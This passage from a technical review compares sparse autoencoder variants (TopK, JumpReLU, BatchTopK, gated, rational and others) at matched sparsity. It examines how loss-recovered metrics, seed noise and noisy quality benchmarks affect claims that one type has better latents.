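It is less clear whether BatchTopK beats JumpReLU. SAEBench places BatchTopK ahead below an L0 of 100, but the two were too close to rank in Ghosh and colleagues' runs on Gemma at an L0 of 80 to 85. Both let the number of active latents vary between tokens, so adaptive sparsity gives BatchTopK an advantage over TopK but not over JumpReLU.

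### How loss recovered hides differences

SAEBench's ranking uses loss recovered. On Pythia-160m, zeroing the activation raises the loss by about 7.4, so delta losses of 0.116 and 0.125, which differ by 7%, become 98.4% and 98.3% loss recovered.

The loss-recovered metric compresses differences most among dense SAEs. Near an L0 of 640 on Pythia, the JumpReLU SAE with 65,536 latents has twice the squared error of the one with 16,384, yet both recover 99.9% of the loss. SAEs with "similar performance" on this metric can therefore differ a lot in reconstruction error.

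On Gemma, losses are rounded to steps of 1/64, or about 0.016, which adds to the problem. With 65,536 latents, TopK and JumpReLU have the same rounded delta loss near an L0 of 20 and 80, and differ by one step near 40. Near 80 the delta loss is 0.094, so one step is a sixth of it.

In these figures, TopK's lead over JumpReLU comes mostly from JumpReLU's higher L0, which is 86 against 80 at that level. An extra 7% or 8% of active latents should lower delta loss by about a quarter of one rounding step, so the rounded losses are too coarse to rank the two. On squared error, which does not have this problem, TopK is only about 2% ahead at this width.

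The apparent convergence above an L0 of 100 depends on the SAE's width and the metric. On the widest Gemma SAEs, the gap in squared error between TopK and JumpReLU stays small, at 1% near an L0 of 320. With 4,096 latents, JumpReLU has 6% less squared error than TopK near the same L0, though both recover 99.3% of the loss. Comparing only loss recovered can therefore make a reversal at high L0 look like a tie.

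### Seeds and noise

SAEBench's released suite has one SAE for each combination of type, width and sparsity, so a lead of 1% or 2% in a single combination may be luck. Agreement across combinations is better evidence. On Pythia, after correcting for L0, TopK has lower error than JumpReLU in 14 of the 15 comparisons up to an L0 of about 320, and the remaining one is inconclusive. Random seeds are very unlikely to produce this pattern, but a fault shared by all the JumpReLU runs could, and more seeds with the same recipe would not reveal it. On Gemma, the type with the lower error changes with width and L0, and the smallest leads cannot be distinguished from noise.

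Repeated runs can also end at different L0 values. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one group of gated SAEs on GPT-2, trained with the same coefficient, ended with L0 values between 54.5 and 61.0. Another group, with a slightly different setting, stayed between 59.7 and 60.0. On a curve with a slope of −0.315, the wider spread corresponds to a difference of about 3.5% in error. This variation mainly moves an SAE along its frontier, so it matters little when a plot shows each run at its actual L0, but it can reverse a close ranking in a table that lists every run at the intended L0 of 64.

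In toy-model experiments, Bal trained three seeds for each setting. TopK had a lower average error than L1 at every L0 tested. At an L0 of about 4, TopK's lead was 0.0037, less than twice the standard deviation of its own error (0.0021), which is weak evidence with only three seeds. At L0 values of 9 to 13, TopK's error was roughly a tenth of L1's, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

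### Does a trainable activation beat its teacher?

The largest recent claim of a gain at matched L0 comes from Yin and colleagues, who take a finished SAE, the teacher, replace its activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, and fine-tune it. The new activation adds 20 parameters, and the fine-tuning uses about 4% of the teacher's training budget. They report that the resulting "rational SAE" has a lower error than its teacher at the same L0 in almost every case.

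They support this with a proof that a better activation exists. For an L1 teacher, the ratio can equal its own input, and because the method sets negative outputs to zero, the activation is then exactly a ReLU. The best rational SAE therefore cannot be worse than the best L1 SAE at any L0.

For JumpReLU teachers, the proof uses a shared correction to the values of the active latents. If the pre-activation partly predicts the error that remains along a latent's direction, each active latent contributes a small average gain $g$, and the total gain is about $gk$ for $k$ active latents. A TopK teacher needs an extra step, because the new activation has to replace the fixed count with a threshold. The number of active latents then varies between tokens by about $\sqrt{k}$, which costs some accuracy:

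$$\text{gain} \ge gk - c\sqrt{k}$$

The gain is certain to be positive only when $k$ is large enough. These results concern the best available activation under the stated assumptions. They don't guarantee that fine-tuning will find it, or that the gain will be large enough to matter.

L1 teachers show large measured gains, with squared error falling by 75% on Pythia-160m and 69% on Gemma 2 2B in the main results. Those two teachers are very dense, with L0 values of 501 and 1,272. On Pythia with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 40, the reduction is 25%. On GPT-2 small, L1 teachers improved at all twelve layers, with squared error falling by 2% to 22% and delta loss by 17% to 64%. The fine-tuning and evaluation text for GPT-2 both came from OpenWebText, which may have helped the fine-tuned SAEs. For the other two models, the evaluation text was separate from the training text.

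To test whether extra training explains some of these gains, Yin and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a frozen ReLU on the Pythia L1 teacher with an L0 of 122. The error barely fell, so they conclude that the trainable activation accounts for 93% of the gain.

The control rules out extra training as the main cause, but attributing 93% of the gain to the activation overstates its effect. The fine-tuning also replaces the L1 penalty with a target-L0 loss, and the paper's appendix reports that fine-tuning with an L1 penalty instead only retraced the teacher's frontier, whatever the coefficient. The new loss with the old activation gives about 7% of the gain, and the new activation with the old penalty gives almost none. Nearly all of the gain requires both changes, so it can't be divided between them.

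The upgraded L1 SAE is still worse than an ordinary TopK SAE. At an L0 of 121, its error is 1.69, compared with about 1.52 for a TopK SAE of the same width. Yin and colleagues estimate, across two sparsity levels on Pythia, that the upgrade closes about 80% of the gap between L1 and TopK. The rest of the gap may remain because the L1 penalty shaped the SAE's directions during the first 500 million tokens and a short fine-tuning run did not undo this.

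For JumpReLU and TopK teachers, the gains are much smaller. The control on Pythia separates them as follows.

| Teacher | Teacher's error (L0) | Frozen activation (L0) | Trainable activation (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 1.34 (155) | 1.33 (155) | 1.31 (157) |
| TopK | 1.30 (160) | 1.29 (161) | 1.24 (161) |

The TopK teacher's error falls by about 4% more than the frozen control's at the same L0, a modest but real gain. The JumpReLU gain is smaller than it looks, because the rational SAE has two more active latents. On the teacher's curve, two more latents would lower the error to between 1.32 and 1.33, leaving a gain of about 1%. Delta loss does not improve.

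On Gemma, where the authors ran no frozen control, the rational SAE lowered the error of 27 of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK teachers. It raised the error of seven others by at most 0.018. Five of those seven were JumpReLU teachers with 65,536 latents, which were tested at six sparsity levels, and the method tied at the sixth level. The claim that a trainable activation improves on its teacher therefore fails for the widest JumpReLU SAEs in the study.

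One of the eight wins in the main results is also within the noise. On Gemma, a JumpReLU teacher had an error of 0.468 at an L0 of 712, while the rational SAE had 0.464 at an L0 of 717, with a standard deviation of 0.007 over three fine-tuning runs. All three runs started from the same teacher, so the standard deviation doesn't include the variation from retraining the teacher with another seed, which might be larger.

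Yin and colleagues tested the rational activation only as an upgrade to SAEs that were already trained. Testing it fairly as a separate type would require training rational, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs from scratch on the same tokens, with the same auxiliary loss and several seeds each.

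## Does the better frontier at equal L0 mean better latents?

Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs usually have both lower reconstruction error at equal L0 and better latents than L1 SAEs. No test so far has been precise enough to tell whether lower error also goes with better latents among these three newer types. In other designs, it sometimes doesn't. On artificial data with known features, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but recover the features best, while matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstruct well but recover the features poorly.

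### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong directions

Gao and colleagues imagine an infinitely wide SAE that reconstructs perfectly with an L0 of 1 but explains nothing. SAEs of ordinary width can have milder versions of this problem.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda trained L1 SAEs on artificial data made of two round clusters, centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The ideal dictionary has one latent for each cluster. An SAE with two latents came close to this ideal when the L1 coefficient was between 1 and 3. A much wider SAE reaches a lower loss by using many more than two latents, regardless of the coefficient or the amount of training data.

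Extra width isn't even necessary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* contains a proof about activations that all lie on one line, $x = a\,v$, where $v$ has length one and $a$ varies between tokens. Take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and give two latents the directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\,v \pm \sin\theta\,u$$

When $a$ is positive, both latents take the value $a/(2\cos\theta)$. Their $u$ components cancel, and the sum is $a\,v$ for any $\theta$ below 90 degrees. Two more latents with the opposite directions handle negative values of $a$. The SAE therefore has an L0 of 2 and no error, even if each direction is almost perpendicular to $v$.

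Using a different perpendicular direction $u'$ gives a second perfect SAE. An active direction in one SAE has cosine similarity $\cos^2\theta$ with an active direction in the other. When $\cos\theta$ is 0.1, this similarity is 0.01, so the two dictionaries have practically nothing in common. Neither is much use for editing the model, because deleting one active latent leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which at $\cos\theta = 0.1$ is 25 times the squared length of the activation.

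The loss of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ counts only reconstruction error, so it does not discourage these solutions the way an L1 penalty does.

### Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

As Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest, part of JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs may come from its larger number of hard-to-interpret latents that fire on over 10% of tokens.

An example with invented numbers shows how such latents can lower the error while adding little to L0. Suppose an SAE with an L0 of 70 explains 80% of the variance in the activations, or a little over 1% per active latent on average. Suppose also that 5% of the variance lies along one direction, with tokens spread evenly on both sides of the mean. Two latents pointing opposite ways along that direction can reconstruct this part of every activation. Each fires on about half of all tokens, and only one fires at a time, so together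 they add 1 to L0 and explain more than four times as much variance as the average active latent.

The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes latents much like these. Most latents that fire on over 10% of tokens have a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires on the same token. SAEs trained from different seeds learn different frequent latents, but these span the same subspace. That is some evidence that the subspace is a real property of the model's activations, though the individual latents are only one of many ways to describe it.

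The DeepMind team later proposed a sparsity penalty that discourages high-frequency latents. In a comment on the post announcing it, *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that these latents might be the axes of a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into rarer latents could raise interpretability scores while moving the dictionary further from what the model represents.

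Frequent latents probably can't explain all of JumpReLU's lead over gated SAEs. The sparsest SAEs have almost none, yet Rajamanoharan's team reports that JumpReLU beat gated at every level of sparsity. How the types compare on frequent latents also depends on the cut-off. When the team counted latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens, gated SAEs had about as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more at high L0. At an L0 of about 70, gated SAEs had an excess of latents firing on 1% to 10% of tokens, while TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a small separate group firing on more than 10%.

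It is unclear whether the loss or the activation function produces the frequent latents. In the forum thread *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, a member of the DeepMind team guessed that training a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 penalty would remove them, but the team had not checked. The rest of the training recipe may also matter. Anthropic had set aside its tanh penalty because of frequent, uninterpretable latents. In August 2024, it reported that SAEs trained with the penalty now had no more of these latents than other variants did and were about as interpretable. Anthropic's best guess was that its newer training recipe had fixed the problem, but it ran no ablation to confirm this.

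### What raters and language models make of the latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also ran a rating study on 81 SAEs, covering gated, TopK and JumpReLU at three layers, three sites in each layer and three sparsity levels (L0 near 20, 75 and 150). Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, in random order, without knowing the SAE's type. They read text that activated the latent to different degrees and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly had a single meaning. The 405 ratings showed no clear difference between the types.

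The study was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Each type received 135 ratings. If raters answered "yes" for 60% of latents, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two types would be about 12 percentage points.

It also had little chance of detecting a problem with frequent latents. These make up at most about 0.06% of the dictionary, so the 270 ratings of TopK and JumpReLU latents had only about a 15% chance of including even one. In a 2025 Google DeepMind research update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that averaging interpretability over randomly chosen latents has this flaw in general. They tried weighting each latent's score by how often it fires. If the 79 most frequent latents in a dictionary of 131,000 are uninterpretable and the rest are interpretable, a plain average falls by 0.06%, but the weighted average falls by 11% if those 79 supply 8 of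 the 70 latents active on a typical token.

The JumpReLU paper's automated test was larger. Gemini Flash, a language model, wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE and then used it to predict the latent's activations. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for gated SAEs, but the correlation varied far more among latents from the same type of SAE. The averages also pool SAEs with very different L0 values, so they don't compare the two types at equal sparsity.

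Gao and colleagues compared TopK with L1 at the same width and a similar L0. They automatically generated short token patterns to explain each latent and tested how well the patterns predicted when it fired. Recall, the share of a latent's activations that its pattern caught, was more than 1.5 times as high for TopK. Precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, was slightly lower, at more than 0.9 times the L1 figure. TopK latents were also generally better at classifying text in 61 labelled tasks. The type with the better frontier therefore had better latents on these measures, but the gap in reconstruction between L1 and TopK is large.

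Anthropic's August 2024 evaluations covered more variants. The team applied the main change from each of six proposals to its own training settings, which removes many differences in recipe, and trained SAEs with about 260,000 latents on a medium-sized model. It then used Claude 3 Haiku to test the latents in two ways. In the sort test, Haiku was shown the strongest examples for two latents and had to choose which latent a new example would activate. In the contrastive test, it was shown two sentences that differed in one concept and had to choose which one activated a given latent.

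The variants beat the L1 baseline, but their scores were too close to rank. The team thought its tests were probably too coarse to tell the variants apart, and suggested choosing one based on other properties, such as ease of use.

The result against L1 is weaker evidence about equal L0 for two reasons. First, Anthropic plotted the scores against squared error rather than L0. At equal error, a variant with a better frontier has fewer active latents than the L1 SAE, and Gao and colleagues found that sparser SAEs are easier to explain with token patterns, so some of the advantage may come from a lower L0. Second, Anthropic chose its scores because they improved along with the training loss when it made L1 SAEs wider or trained them for longer, so the scores are likely to agree with the frontier.

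### Testing against known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate the activations themselves, so they don't have to judge interpretability. Each activation has 768 entries and is a sum of, on average, 34 feature directions from a fixed list of 16,384. Some features tend to occur together, and some can occur only when a broader one is present, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

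They trained L1, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five seeds at each L0 and a controller to keep L1 and JumpReLU on target. Two scores measure recovery of the true features. The first, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs latents one to one with true features and averages how closely their directions agree:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(M,N)}\sum_{(j,i)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j\cdot g_i|$$

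Here $g_i$ is a true direction and $N$ is the number of true features. The second score, F1, combines precision and recall to measure whether each latent fires exactly when its feature is present.

| Type | Reconstruction | Recovery of true features |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | best | poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | in between | in between |
| Matryoshka | poor | best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 |
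| L1 | poor | poor in most settings |

BatchTopK and JumpReLU had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, and were very close on MCC and reconstruction, so the benchmark gives no reason to prefer either one's latents. It did not include gated or plain TopK SAEs.

When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more from one activation to the next, L1 SAEs surprisingly had the highest MCC of all five types, although every type's F1 score fell. They don't know why L1 did best. If features in language models vary that much in strength, L1 dictionaries could be better than their frontier suggests.

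Matching pursuit SAEs show how a better frontier can mislead. They choose each latent to fit the error left by the previous ones. The researchers reduced the dimension of the activations while keeping the same number of features, which makes the true directions overlap more. The SAEs then used accidental overlaps to reconstruct the activations, so they explained more of the variance while their MCC and F1 fell. Inference-time optimisation also chooses latents this way, so the same caution applies to it.

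Even the best SAEs fell well short of a logistic regression trained on the activations with the correct labels, which reached an average F1 of 0.974. Every feature in this data is a linear direction, as SAEs assume, so nonlinear features can't explain the gap. Real models may also have nonlinear features, and nobody knows how many features they have or how strongly those features are correlated. The rankings may therefore change on a language model, though Matryoshka SAEs also did better on SAEBench's quality tests than on its frontier.

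### Whether one L0 suits every type

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025), by the same two researchers, argues that there is a right L0, set by how many features the model uses at once, and that an SAE forced below it learns latents that mix features. Frontier plots instead treat any reasonably low L0 as a valid choice.

When L0 is too low, mixing correlated features in one latent can reduce reconstruction error. Suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and B is present on half of the tokens that contain A but rarely elsewhere. If only one latent may fire, a latent pointing exactly along A leaves a squared error of 1 when B is present and 0 when it is absent, or 0.5 on average. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards B lowers the average error to 0.19. If two latents may fire, mixing no longer helps, because separate latents for A and B reconstruct every token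 exactly, while the tilted latent increases the error on tokens with A alone.

The paper proves a general version of this result and demonstrates it with artificial data. On the 50-feature data, whose true L0 is 11, an SAE built from the true directions had a squared error of 4.88 when run at an L0 of 5. An SAE trained at the same L0 had an error of 2.73, although its latents were mixtures. A frontier plot would therefore have ranked the correct dictionary below the trained one. Training at an L0 of 18 also mixed some latents but left many others correct, whereas training at an L0 of 5 affected every latent.

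Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so the researchers propose an indirect diagnostic. If latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more alike. The diagnostic is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

On the artificial data, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and about 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Sparse probing worked best near the L0 below which $c_{dec}$ rose sharply.

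If those values are right, a comparison at a single L0 is slightly unfair to one type or the other. At an L0 of 200, BatchTopK would be at its best and JumpReLU would be too sparse. If each type were compared at its own best L0, squared error could not be used to rank them, because on a curve with a slope of −0.315, raising L0 from 200 to 275 alone lowers the error by about 10%. The comparison would then need a measure of latent quality.

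But the difference between 200 and 250 to 300 is imprecise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that some of the curves have broad minima, and that $c_{dec}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the exact optimum. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum lies somewhere in a long, shallow stretch. They also suspect that an L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same SAE. The right value may also depend on width. In *SynthSAEBench*, they judged an L0 of about 25 a good setting for most SAEs, although the data had 34 active features, perhaps because the SAEs had room for only a quarter of the features.

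A reasonable defense of frontier plots is that they don't require knowing the right L0, because a sweep shows the error across a range of L0 values. Someone who thinks the right L0 is 200 can compare the curves there, and an SAE type with the lowest error across the whole range also has the lowest error at the right L0, if the range includes it. Researchers can also test the latents of every SAE in the sweep, as in the sparse probing results.

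That reply addresses the choice of L0, but not the finding that mixing features can lower error. Below the right L0, an SAE type might have lower error because it learns better features or because it mixes them more effectively, and the plot looks the same either way. Most of the reported gaps among the newer types are in this range, since SAEBench's rankings separate the types mainly below an L0 of 100. BatchTopK and JumpReLU had similar diagnostics at low L0, which suggests neither mixes much more than the other. There is no such comparison for gated and plain TopK SAEs.

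The best L0 also depends on what the SAE is for. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that as L0 increased, latents became harder to explain with token patterns, while probing scores improved and then got worse.

### How small a difference the quality scores can detect

If reconstruction error can't settle which latents are better, the ranking has to come from quality scores, and these are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin reran SAEBench's evaluations five times on one JumpReLU SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score over the five runs, the gap between two SAEs, each scored once, has to exceed

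$$2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

before it is reliable at the 95% level.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing with 5 latents, 5 datasets | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier (SCR, 10 latents) | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
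| Disabling the classifier for one class only (TPP, 50 latents) | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

These thresholds cover only the noise in the evaluation, and retraining an SAE from a new seed adds more. To measure this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the variants reliably, and four of those seven were reconstruction measures. The other three were the 113-dataset probing scores with one latent and with five, and a score for changing one fact about an entity without disturbing others. For many of the remaining scores, the best variant changed with the seed.

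Very different SAEs were easier to separate. When Chanin compared BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with a $k$ of 50 or 100, the scores gave broadly similar rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. Among the four similar Matryoshka variants, the correlation was 0.08, so the rankings were almost unrelated.

Some scores are unreliable even without noise. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP got worse as the SAEs trained longer. On artificial data, SCR with 10 latents ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Sparse probing tracked true quality better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for most tasks on features the SAEs could learn. But on the simplest tasks, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 with a 16-latent probe, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

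The interpretability scores also fail to detect wrong decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained SAE, so that each latent fired on the same text but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The SAE's automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. An SAE with random weights scored 0.694 in the same test. The DeepMind rating study and Anthropic's two tests also judge a latent by the text that activates it, so they could not have detected this error.

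The audit did not include gated or plain TopK SAEs trained on a language model. If those types differ from JumpReLU by about as much as the Matryoshka variants differ from one another, chance would largely determine which type wins on a single run of most of these scores.
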